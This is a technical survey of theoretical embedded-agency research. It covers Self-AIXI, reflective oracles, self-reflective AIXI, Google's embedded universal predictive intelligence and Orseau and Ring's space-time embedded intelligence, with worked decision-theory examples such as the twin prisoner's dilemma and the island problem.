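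In the five-and-ten problem, one of AIXI's hypotheses is that the reward equals the value of the bill. This hypothesis predicts a reward of 10 for taking the $10, however unlikely AIXI is to take it. AIXI also can't reject the $10 because of a proof about its own choice, since its formula evaluates each action by using it as an input to the environment. A dogmatic prior could still make AIXI expect no reward from the $10, but taking it once would refute a simple belief of that kind.

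Levi accepts that, on his view, Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. If an agent has probabilities for what the predictor expects, and knows how likely each choice is given each prediction and vice versa, it can calculate a probability for its own choice. His conclusion is hard to accept when other people can read the agent's source code.

Spohn himself later tried to include such cases. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn, 2012) adds a variable for the agent's decision state, the beliefs and desires that lead to its choice. If the agent is already committed to one-boxing, that state can cause both the prediction and the act. He now argues that even causal decision theorists should take one box.

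Demski and Garrabrant point out that the right answer to the five-and-ten problem seems obvious to us because we look at it from outside. We have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, leaving a gap where we can put a different agent, and they think making this division is most of what solving the problem takes. AIXI's designer made the same division by giving it an action channel. An agent inside the world could try to make the division itself by replacing its own output with "$10" wherever it appears in its model. But if the world also contains a copy of the agent, or a predictor that runs its code, the agent has to decide whether to replace the output there too.

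## Self-AIXI and reflective oracles: agents that can represent themselves

The agents in the five-and-ten problem went wrong by predicting the choice they were still making. An agent could instead predict only its later choices and make the present one by maximizing expected reward. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed such an agent, called Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023).

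Self-AIXI was designed to save computation. AIXI searches through every possible future and starts again after each percept. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero avoid some of this work by training a network to predict the moves that their own search will find. Self-AIXI replaces the search entirely with prediction.

### Predicting later actions instead of planning them

Self-AIXI has two mixtures. The first, ψ, covers environments and works like AIXI's. The second, ζ, covers policies:

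ζ(a_t | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) π(a_t | h).

Here ω(π | h) is the current weight of policy π. Policies gain weight by predicting the agent's actions, and environments gain weight by predicting its percepts.

Let Q(h, a) be the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and ζ generates all its later actions. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. AIXI's formula also maximizes over actions at every later step, whereas Self-AIXI's averages over the later actions that ζ predicts.

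Suppose staying in a room gives a reward of 0.4, and picking up a coin in the next room gives a reward of 1. Half of ζ's weight is on policies that pick up coins and half on policies that never do. Self-AIXI therefore values the next room at 0.5 and goes in. Once there, it picks up the coin, because 1 is more than the 0 it would get otherwise. This rules out the policies that never pick up coins, so the agent values the next such room at 1. AIXI would have assumed from the start that it would pick up the coin, but Self-AIXI had to learn this from its own behavior.

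Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

### Two assumptions behind the convergence claim

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. More exactly, in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the value of Self-AIXI's policy and the highest possible value goes to zero, with both values calculated under the mixture ψ. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI may still miss the best policy in the true environment.

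The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's policy, π_S, is one of the policies in its own mixture, ζ. This grain of truth about the agent itself allows ζ to learn to predict the agent's actions. Once ζ predicts them well, maximizing over the present action gains almost nothing, because ζ already assigns high probability to the best one.

That rules out improvements from changing one action, but a better policy might require changing several. To rule this out too, Catt and colleagues add a condition that they call "sensible off-policy". Call the difference between the best possible value and the value the agent expects its shortfall. The condition limits the expected shortfall after any next action, including one the agent wouldn't take, to 1 + α times the shortfall along its own path. If changing one action gains less than β on average, the expected shortfall is then less than

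β / (1 − γ(1 + α)),

where γ is the factor by which each step's reward counts for less than the one before. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 18β. The formula works only if 1 + α is below 1/γ, so here α has to be below about 0.11.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds outside some exotic cases. They assumed that π_S was in its own class without constructing an interesting class for which this is true. This assumption is demanding because AIXI's policy is not among the programs AIXI considers.

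### An oracle that can answer questions about its users

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, explain why Solomonoff's method can't predict itself. Some of its hypotheses are programs that loop forever, and to avoid getting stuck on them, the predictor needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a program ever stops. But this oracle handles only ordinary programs, and a predictor that uses it is not one. A stronger oracle could handle that predictor, but predicting programs that use the stronger oracle would require an even stronger one. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that this problem arises for every oracle with deterministic answers.

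A reflective oracle escapes the problem by answering some questions at random. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a threshold p. The program may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give these rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
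- Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

The hard case is a program T that does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts. T asks the oracle whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. Suppose q is less than 1/2. T then outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle has to answer yes every time, which would make q equal to 1.
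2. Suppose q is more than 1/2. T then outputs 0 more than half the time, so the oracle has to answer no every time, which would make q equal to 0.
3. Suppose q is exactly 1/2. T then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer.

Only the third case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers yes with probability 0.5 here. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, that probability would have to be 0.7. Mathematicians have proved that a single oracle can follow the rules for all programs at once.

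The rules also cover programs that may never finish. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which the oracle picks a fixed probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and answers every query as if T output 1 with that probability. T's completed probabilities then add up to 1, which removes the missing probability that could make joint AIXI keep expecting its percepts to stop.

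Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle isn't strong enough to solve the halting problem. Its random answers remove too much information.

### How the agent enters its own class

With a reflective oracle, one program can estimate another's probabilities by repeated halving. The first query tests whether a probability is above 1/2. The second tests whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024.

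Choosing an action is harder, because two actions may have exactly equal values, and no finite number of estimates would reveal the tie. Similar ties contributed to AIXI being so hard to compute. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the problem with one query. If the actions a and b have values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, they build a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ [1 + V(a) − V(b)]

and ask the oracle whether this is above 1/2. For values of 0.50 and 0.49, the probability is 0.505, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and the agent loses nothing by following it.

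The agent's policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle, like its hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues used this approach to define a reflective AIXI, whose environment can contain other reflective AIXIs.

It also provides the first assumption behind Self-AIXI's convergence. Wyeth and colleagues construct a mixture ζ that belongs to the class of policies using the oracle and, up to a constant factor, gives each of them at least its share of the probability. The same kind of query then puts π_S in the class too. (They also correct a formula in the original paper that leaves the weights on policies unchanged when the agent considers its present action. Taken literally, it would make Self-AIXI a causal decision theorist for one step.)

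### Agents that predict each other

The same construction works when the agents predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Either player could exploit a predictable opponent, so two players who simulated each other would never settle on a choice.

Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which policies in the class the others follow. Small classes with this property are easy to find. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The class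 contains the policies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and defect forever after. A player who is unsure which of these policies the other follows has a best response in the same class. Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property.

The policies that use a reflective oracle are a much larger class with this property, and they include every computable policy. In matching pennies, the oracle breaks ties between heads and tails randomly, so players who maximize reward can still randomize.

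Wyeth and colleagues use this class to prove that Bayesian players of a known repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing only its own policy. They credit the 2016 paper with the first solution to the grain of truth problem but say that it didn't correctly formulate or prove this result. In an unknown game, a player may expect an action to be so bad that it never tries it, as AIXI did with the locked door. The convergence theorem for unknown games therefore uses Thompson sampling, which explores more.

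All the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate people. The assumption is more natural when one agent uses the oracle to model both itself and its world.

### What the oracle does for joint prediction

The oracle also helps an agent that uses a single distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI's mixture could fail to learn even a rule as simple as each percept copying the action before it. Normalizing the mixture is known to fix this only for deterministic rules.

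Kusum proves that the reflective version learns both deterministic and random rules, whatever process generates the actions. The proof constructs a hypothesis that uses the rule to predict percepts and the predictor's own probabilities for everything else. The oracle makes those probabilities available to other programs in the class, so the hypothesis has positive weight, whereas without the oracle it might fall outside the class. The hypothesis predicts actions as well as the predictor does, so the two can differ only in how well they predict percepts.

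If the rule takes k bits to describe, the expected sum of squared errors on the percepts is at most

(k + C) ln 2 / 2,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. When k + C is 100, the bound is about 35. For the normalized mixture without an oracle, the known bound grows exponentially with k. Kusum's theorem also covers the slot machine that pays out 75% of the time.

The guarantee applies to the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, but not to predictions about what would have followed other actions.

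### Computable in the limit

Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that they approach the oracle's, although nobody can tell when they are close enough. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, as originally defined for an infinite future, is not limit computable, though an approximately optimal version is. Wyeth and Hutter regard the oracle's limit computability as a major advantage of reflective AIXI.

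The algorithm builds a table of answers to the first k queries, rounding each probability to a multiple of 2^−k. It runs every program in the table for k steps and checks whether the answers break the oracle's rules. If they don't, it extends the table to one more query. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another table.

This is far from practical. A useful agent would need far more than ten queries, and even ten have more than 10^30 possible tables, though the search need not visit them all. A longer run can also change any of the answers. Wyeth and Hutter add that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program. The oracle removes the circularity from self-prediction, but no agent that fits inside a physical computer could use it exactly.

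### Self-reflective AIXI

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines the oracle, the joint distribution and Self-AIXI's way of choosing actions. His agent, self-reflective AIXI, has a single reflective mixture ξ_R over whole histories. The agent conditions ξ_R on each action it could take now and predicts what follows, including its own later actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

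Wyeth shows that, with a shared oracle, this agent's beliefs agree with Self-AIXI's up to a constant factor, even though Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself and the world separate. Let ψζ be the distribution that uses ζ for actions and ψ for percepts.

1. One program with the oracle can combine ζ and ψ in this way. It is therefore a hypothesis in ξ_R, so ξ_R is at least some constant times ψζ.
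2. The percept predictions of ξ_R form an environment in ψ's class, and its action predictions form a policy in ζ's class. Both have positive weight, so ψζ is at least some constant times ξ_R.

The second step isn't available for Solomonoff's ordinary mixture, because a lower semicomputable distribution can have one-step predictions that are not lower semicomputable. In Wyeth's reading, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not part of its world. Meulemans and colleagues still classify Self-AIXI as decoupled from its environment, because it starts with separate beliefs about itself and its environment.

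Self-reflective AIXI learns to avoid the radioactive room because it predicts its own later actions. Once it has spent enough time in the room, it predicts that about four in five of its actions on another visit will be smashes. It therefore values the room at 0.2 per step and the corridor at 0.5, and stays in the corridor. AIXI and joint AIXI went back in because they assumed they would clean.

Self-reflective AIXI assumes that its current action will be carried out as chosen. If faulty wiring always swapped "clean" and "smash", the agent would keep choosing "clean" and smashing things, while hardened AIXI could learn to choose "smash". Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to happen when it has control.

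### Very improbable actions

Like joint AIXI, the agent never has to divide by zero. One of the hypotheses in ξ_R is that fair coin tosses generate the entire history. This hypothesis gives any string of n bits a probability of 2^−n, so ξ_R gives that string a probability of at least 2^−n times the hypothesis's weight. If the weight is 2^−10, a 30-bit history has a probability of at least 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

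The prediction for a very improbable action can still be absurd, as it was for the agent that turned right only after a cosmic ray. Suppose an agent has read its own source code and is almost certain that it will take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill. It believes it could still take the $10 through a random pick, in which case it keeps the money, or through a malfunction, in which case it drops the money. If it assigns these two cases probabilities of 2^−50 and 2^−45, then conditional on taking the $10, a malfunction is 32 times as likely as a random pick. The expected value of taking the $10 is therefore $10/33, or about 30 cents, so the agent takes the $5.

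If the two probabilities were reversed, the agent would take the $10. The agreement between ξ_R and ψζ doesn't help, because it holds only up to a constant factor, which can be large. If the factor is 2^20, one mixture can give an outcome of an untaken action a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it one in a million. Wyeth's list of open problems includes how the agent behaves as some of its actions become very improbable, a problem that still needs a precise statement.

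### Sink or swim

The agent can also be wrong about what it would do after an untaken action. Wyeth credits the following example to a researcher who uses the name Diffractor. An agent on one island would like to live on another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to drown. It would much rather stay where it is than drown.

Suppose the home island gives a reward of 0.6 per step and the other island gives 1. The reward is 0 in the step when the agent jumps and in every step after it drowns. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, staying is worth 0.6. Jumping is worth 0.9 if the agent swims and 0 if it drowns. If the agent expects to swim with probability p, jumping is worth 0.9p, so it jumps only if p is greater than 2/3.

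| | Predicted chance of swimming | Value of jumping | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, knowing these rewards | assumes the best action | 0.9 | 0.6 | jump |
| Self-AIXI | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 | stay |
| Self-AIXI | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.6 | jump |

In the water, Self-AIXI would always swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. But the agent in the middle row never enters the water. The policies "stay, but swim if in the water" and "stay, but sink if in the water" predict the same actions on land, so staying never changes their relative weights. The agent with the coin corrected its self-model because its first estimate was high enough to make it go into the next room.

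This example is like the locked door, except that the agent knows exactly what the world would do and is uncertain only about itself. It also shows how the "sensible off-policy" condition can fail. On land, the agent's shortfall is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. In the water, the best policy is worth 1 and the agent expects 0.5, so its shortfall is 0.5. The shortfall in the water is therefore about 1.67 times the shortfall on land, but the proof requires a ratio below 1.11.

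Wyeth objects that the condition, which he calls "reasonable off-policy", essentially assumes the conclusion. In this example, the condition amounts to the agent knowing that it would swim, though it has never been in the water. Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the condition holds for any pair of policy and environment classes.

The agent would jump if it planned its later actions as AIXI does, but it would then assume that it would behave well in the radioactive room too. Wyeth thinks some tradeoff like this may be unavoidable.

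### Trusting oneself

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one, namely that the agent is nearly certain what kind of agent it is. Let μ be a deterministic environment, and let μ^π_S be the distribution over histories when self-reflective AIXI acts in it. His theorem states that for any ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that, if

ξ_R ≥ (1 − δ) μ^π_S,

then the agent's policy is within ε of the best one for μ. In other words, an agent that always picks the best next action, and is confident that it will keep doing so, should do almost as well as one that plans everything in advance.

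The idea is plausible. If the agent's self-model matched its policy after every history, including those that never occur, the agent on the island would know that it would swim, so it would jump.

But Wyeth later added a notice to the post saying that the theorem is "currently broken". The proof wrongly assumes that the agent never underestimates the value of actions it won't take.

In the island example, suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.99 to a correct description of itself and its world, in which it stays on land. The other 0.01 is on hypotheses in which it sometimes jumps, and in almost all of these it then sinks. When the agent considers jumping, it conditions on an action to which the correct description gives probability zero. This reduces that description's weight to zero, and under the remaining hypotheses jumping is worth almost nothing. The agent therefore stays, as the correct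 description predicted, and gets 0.6 instead of 0.9 despite being 99% sure of the truth about itself. Raising the 99% to 99.9999% would change nothing, because conditioning on the jump reduces the correct description's weight to zero however large it was.

Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The notice was still on the post in May 2026, and Wyeth had not announced a repair in any post title by mid-August. In July 2026, one of the open questions listed by AIXI Labs, a new safety lab where Wyeth works, was still how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

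## Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence: agents facing copies of themselves

Self-reflective AIXI uses one distribution to predict both its own actions and its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues at Google arrived at a similar design while studying how agents learn when other agents are learning about them. If two AI systems run the same program, each one's choices are evidence about what the other will do. The team works out what agents that use this evidence would believe and do.

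### Beliefs about whole universes

These agents' hypotheses are universes. A universe λ assigns probabilities to whole histories, so it describes both a policy, λ(a_t | h), and an environment, λ(e_t | h a_t), which may contain other agents. The agent's belief is a weighted mixture of universes, ρ = Σ w(λ) λ. Like joint AIXI, the agent updates the weights on both its own actions and its percepts, and it evaluates an action by conditioning ρ on that action.

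Suppose two universes have equal weight. In universe A, the agent presses the left button 90% of the time, and a lamp shines green 90% of the time. In universe B, both figures are 10%. The button doesn't affect the lamp in either universe. But if the agent presses left, its probability for A rises to 0.9, and its probability for a green lamp becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that updated only on percepts would give a green lamp a probability of 0.5.

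Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs coupled. They point out that a conventional agent could make the same predictions if its only hypothesis were an environment where pressing left is followed by green 82% of the time. It would make the same choices but be certain of a false causal explanation. It would also have nothing left to learn by exploring, whereas the embedded agent still has reason to find out which universe it is in.

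### Measuring similarity

Let w(π) be the total weight of all universes that contain the policy π, and w(ν) the total weight of those that contain the environment ν. The degree of functional similarity in a universe λ made up of π and ν is

S(λ) = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν)) ].

The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, the number of bits that learning one reveals about the other. In the lamp example, S is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit for each universe, because an agent that knew its own policy would know how the lamp behaves.

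Real agents can be similar because they share an origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or animals that share genes. They can also independently arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases from any other kind of coupling, and its value would also be positive if the agent expected to meet its opposite.

Coupled beliefs can speed up learning. Solomonoff's bound limits the total prediction loss to log(1/w(λ)) for an agent with coupled beliefs, and to log(1/(w(π)w(ν))) for one that holds the same beliefs about itself and its environment separately. The two bounds differ by S(λ). They are upper bounds, so a large S(λ) doesn't guarantee better predictions in a particular universe, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that coupled beliefs do at least as well on average over the prior.

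A prior that favors short programs produces this coupling automatically. Up to a constant, S(λ) is roughly the length of the shortest description of the policy, plus that of the environment, minus that of the two together. If the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and its opponent runs an unrelated policy of the same length, describing the universe takes about 2,000 bits. If the opponent runs the same policy, the description can include the policy once with a short instruction to use it twice, which takes only a little over 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior is coupled for any choice of universal computer, and that S has no upper limit. The proof constructs policies and environments that share a long subroutine.

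### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Let p be the agent's probability that the other player will act as it does, whichever action it takes. Conditioning on the action gives these expected rewards:

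- Cooperate: 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- Defect: 1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is better when p is above 3/4. Against a perfect copy, p is 1, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

Intervening leaves the probability that the other player cooperates at some value q, whatever the agent does:

- Cooperate: 2q
- Defect: 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every q. It is also better for every p, because p describes how the two choices are correlated and intervening ignores that correlation.

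A causal decision theorist would stop there, because the agent's choice has no effect on its copy's. Meulemans and colleagues accept this. In every universe in their model of repeated games, one player's action has no influence on the other's in the same round. The two actions are connected only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. They also show that a conventional agent can learn to cooperate if it gives enough weight to an environment where the opponent instantly copies its action, though they describe this belief as causally incorrect. A causal theorist could object that the embedded agent behaves as if it believed the same thing.

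They reply that intervening is the right method for an agent that really is separate from the system it models, because its action disturbs that system from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of how its universe unfolds, so treating its choice as an outside intervention discards evidence about what will happen.

This is a good reason to condition when the goal is prediction, but it is less convincing as an argument about choice. A causal theorist can agree that cooperators tend to meet cooperators and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. The reply also leads to the wrong answer when an agent is deciding whether to pet a kitten. That decision is just as much a part of the universe, so by the same argument the agent should leave the kitten alone, even though petting it does no harm.

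### Finding out that the other player is a copy

The players may not know at first that they are identical. In one of the paper's examples, they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other having the same policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

The players are in fact identical and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move. Let m be the total prior weight of the policies that would have made all the moves so far. The copy hypothesis needs one policy that fits the history, so its weight is now αm. The independent hypothesis needs two, so its weight is (1 − α)m². The probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

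α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Each player cooperates once the probability that the other player is a copy exceeds 1/2. Conditioning favors cooperation when the other player's probability of cooperating is more than 1/2 higher if the player cooperates than if it defects. In this model, that difference equals the probability of a copy.

Suppose α is 0.1 and each of the first four mutual defections halves m:

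| Mutual defections so far | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | defect |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 | defect |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 | cooperate |

They then cooperate forever, since m can't rise again. But if the prior gives enough weight to policies that keep defecting, m never drops below 1/9 and the same two players defect forever.

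Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity supports a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits as one with two different agents. They seem to count this saving twice, since their prior already gives a pair of identical policies the weight of one policy and a pair of different policies the product of two weights. There are also vastly more different pairs than identical ones, which makes up for their smaller individual weights. α then only has to reflect how easily the universal computer can describe copying, which could make it large or small.

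### Equilibria between similar agents

The only Nash equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players keep their policies when one player changes its own. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives that drop this assumption.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy has the highest expected reward according to that player's beliefs, conditioned on its own actions. Those beliefs must also give the correct probabilities for the histories that the players actually produce.

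If both players are certain to cooperate, conditioning on defection gives 0/0. The paper defines the missing value as a limit in which both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, as ε shrinks to zero. For every ε > 0, a player that defects expects the other to defect too. Cooperating then has a payoff of 2 and defecting has a payoff of 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

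One could instead give probability ε to the case where this player defects and the other cooperates. In the limit, both players are again certain to cooperate, but defecting would now yield 3. Cooperation is therefore rational only under the first set of beliefs, even though both sets agree about everything that happens.

An *embedded equilibrium* settles this by giving all players the same distribution q over the universes they consider possible. They use the true probabilities for actions that someone might take and q for the rest. This shared distribution could reflect genetic kinship, or a designer running the same program in every player.

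| Equilibrium | What a player assumes about the other when it considers a different action | Can both cooperate in a single round? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The other's policy stays the same | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever its own beliefs imply | Yes |
| Embedded | Whatever the shared distribution q implies | Yes, if q links the players' choices |

Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium for a q that keeps the other policies fixed, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium. The reverse doesn't hold in either case.

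The main convergence theorem is about games that repeat forever, where the players see all past actions and know their own rewards. It assumes that:

- each player's mixture has a grain of truth, so it covers the actual universe, including that player's own policy;
- each mixture gives every finite history a positive probability;
- each player plans all the way ahead and picks the best action according to its mixture.

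Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players are in a subjective embedded equilibrium up to an error of ε in their predictions. If they all use the same mixture, their behavior also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The grain of truth is the hardest condition to meet, and MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* lists it among the problems facing embedded agents. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with either a reflective oracle or their own reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the predictions of the mixture it helps to define. The inductor leaves out the probability lost to programs that stall, whereas a reflective oracle can assign it arbitrarily. With the inductor, however, all the players must share one prior, and they can plan only approximately and a limited number of steps ahead. Neither the oracle nor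 the inductor could run on a real computer.

The paper compares these agents to current foundation models, which can predict actions and observations as a single sequence. Many AI agents may also run on the same model, which would make them functionally similar. But foundation models learn by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes, while the theory's agents update one prior over an unbroken history. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem to train a model that reliably approximates the predictions of the theory's agents.

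### How far ahead the agent plans

The paper also describes agents that choose only their next k actions and use ρ to predict the rest of their behavior. With k = 1, the agent treats its present action as evidence about its own later actions, as well as about everyone else. With a larger k, the agent assumes it will take the best action at each of the next k steps and treats each of those planned actions as evidence about what follows.

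This can change the decision. Suppose two copies can each train today and turn up for a match tomorrow. Training reduces a player's reward by 1 and doesn't affect the match, which gives each player a reward of 2 if both turn up and nothing otherwise. Neither sees whether the other trained. The copies are equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If they are reliable, each trains with probability 0.9 and turns up with probability 0.9. If they are unreliable, both probabilities are 0.1.

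| | Value of training | Value of not training | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.46 | 0.18 | train |
| k = 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | don't train |

The one-step planner trains because training is evidence that both copies will turn up. The two-step planner already assumes that it will turn up itself, and counts that as evidence that its copy will too. Training then adds too little further evidence to be worthwhile.

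An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may also never learn to act like one that plans all the way ahead, even with a grain of truth. For any number of steps k, Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a universal computer for which this happens. The computer makes the agent almost certain that it would return to its usual action after trying another for k steps. The result also covers Self-AIXI, and it disproves the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their off-policy condition fails only in exotic cases. Agents that plan further and further ahead over time avoid the problem.

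### Actions nobody takes

The convergence theorem guarantees accurate predictions only for what the players actually do. Meulemans and colleagues write that beliefs about other histories "can be incorrect yet are never falsified by observation", although the agent needs these beliefs to plan.

Knowing the rewards limits how wrong these beliefs can make an agent's choices. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no subjective embedded equilibrium has one player cooperating while the other defects, because the cooperator gets 0 and knows that defecting would give at least 1. This limit disappears if the players have to learn the rewards. The paper proves that, in any environment, any deterministic policies then form a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

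Coupled beliefs may make this worse. An agent with the dogmatic prior keeps to its policy because it expects to be punished for any departure. An embedded agent can also treat a departure as evidence that it was in a bad universe all along.

The embedded equilibrium avoids such private errors only because somebody has supplied q. Nothing the players observe can show whether q is right about an action nobody takes. The paper acknowledges that any way of evaluating counterfactuals needs assumptions, so it calls the embedded equilibrium a "common knowledge" concept instead of using the usual term, "objective".

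Meulemans and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to asking what would have happened if a deterministic program had produced a different output. That question still has no precise mathematical form. Their agent doesn't know which program it is running, so it can consider what happens in the universes where it takes a given action. But that uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns to predict itself, and its beliefs about an action it doesn't take increasingly depend on universes it has almost ruled out.

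Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it and the other player are identical and always cooperate. It assigns the remaining 1% to a universe where the players are unrelated, the agent defects half the time, and the other player cooperates 90% of the time. Conditioning on defection rules out the universe with identical players, so defecting has an expected reward of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, compared with about 2 for cooperating. The agent therefore defects, although it was 99% sure that it was a cooperator playing against its copy.

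## Space-time embedded intelligence and updateless decision theory: choosing programs and policies instead of actions

The agent that defected against its copy went wrong by asking what would follow from a single action it was almost sure not to take. Some researchers have instead tried asking what would follow from choosing the agent's whole program, or its rule for turning observations into actions.

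### Moving the agent into its world

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) starts from Shane Legg's intelligence measure, which scores a policy by the reward it would earn in every computable environment, with simpler environments weighted more. AIXI gets the highest score, but on a real computer it would calculate forever and never act. Orseau and Ring then drop, in stages, the assumption that the agent is outside its environment.

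"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" begins by limiting the agent's computing resources, an idea it takes from Stuart Russell. At each step, the agent's program gets a fixed amount of time and memory, and if it doesn't finish, the agent takes a default action. The program outputs both an action and the program that will run at the next step, so it can rewrite itself. The environment still receives only the actions.

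The next stage, space embedding, puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can read and change both. The program now only proposes its successor, and the environment returns the program that runs next. Separate channels for actions and percepts become unnecessary, because the environment can write an observation straight into the agent's memory. But a computer outside the world, with unlimited power, still runs the code.

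Space-time embedding removes that computer too. The environment runs the code, so the physics of the world determines how much computation the agent gets. The agent is then just a string of bits, and its value is

V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) [γ_t u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)].

Here π_1 is the starting program and π_t is whatever that part of the world contains at step t. The distribution ρ describes how the world develops, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The best program is

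π* = argmax V(π_1), over all starting programs π_1 of at most l bits.

Without the limit l, the best program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, and the agent can grow afterwards if the environment allows it.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a block of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose they do so with probability 0.1 per step if the heart is unshielded and 0.01 if it is shielded. The heart then lasts 10 steps on average without a shield and 100 with one. If the shield takes 300 bits and l is 200, the designer has to find a shorter design.

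### The designer's counterfactual

This approach easily handles several of the earlier problems. A designer would reject a program that kept going back into the radioactive room, because ρ includes what radiation does to the circuits. The designer can also compare processors, which hardened AIXI couldn't do. Self-reference doesn't cause trouble either, because Orseau and Ring score each program by what would happen if it ran, whether or not it reasons about itself.

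The counterfactual is now about the starting program. V(π_1) evaluates what would follow if someone put the program π_1 in the world, and ρ must give a prediction for every program of up to l bits, although the designer will install only one. The formula takes the starting program as an input from outside, much as AIXI's environments take an action.

Orseau and Ring acknowledge this. The environment computes everything the agent does, so they write that "genuine choice is exercised only by" whatever defines the starting program, such as its programmers. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too. If ρ also describes the programmers, choosing a program raises the old question of whether to condition or intervene.

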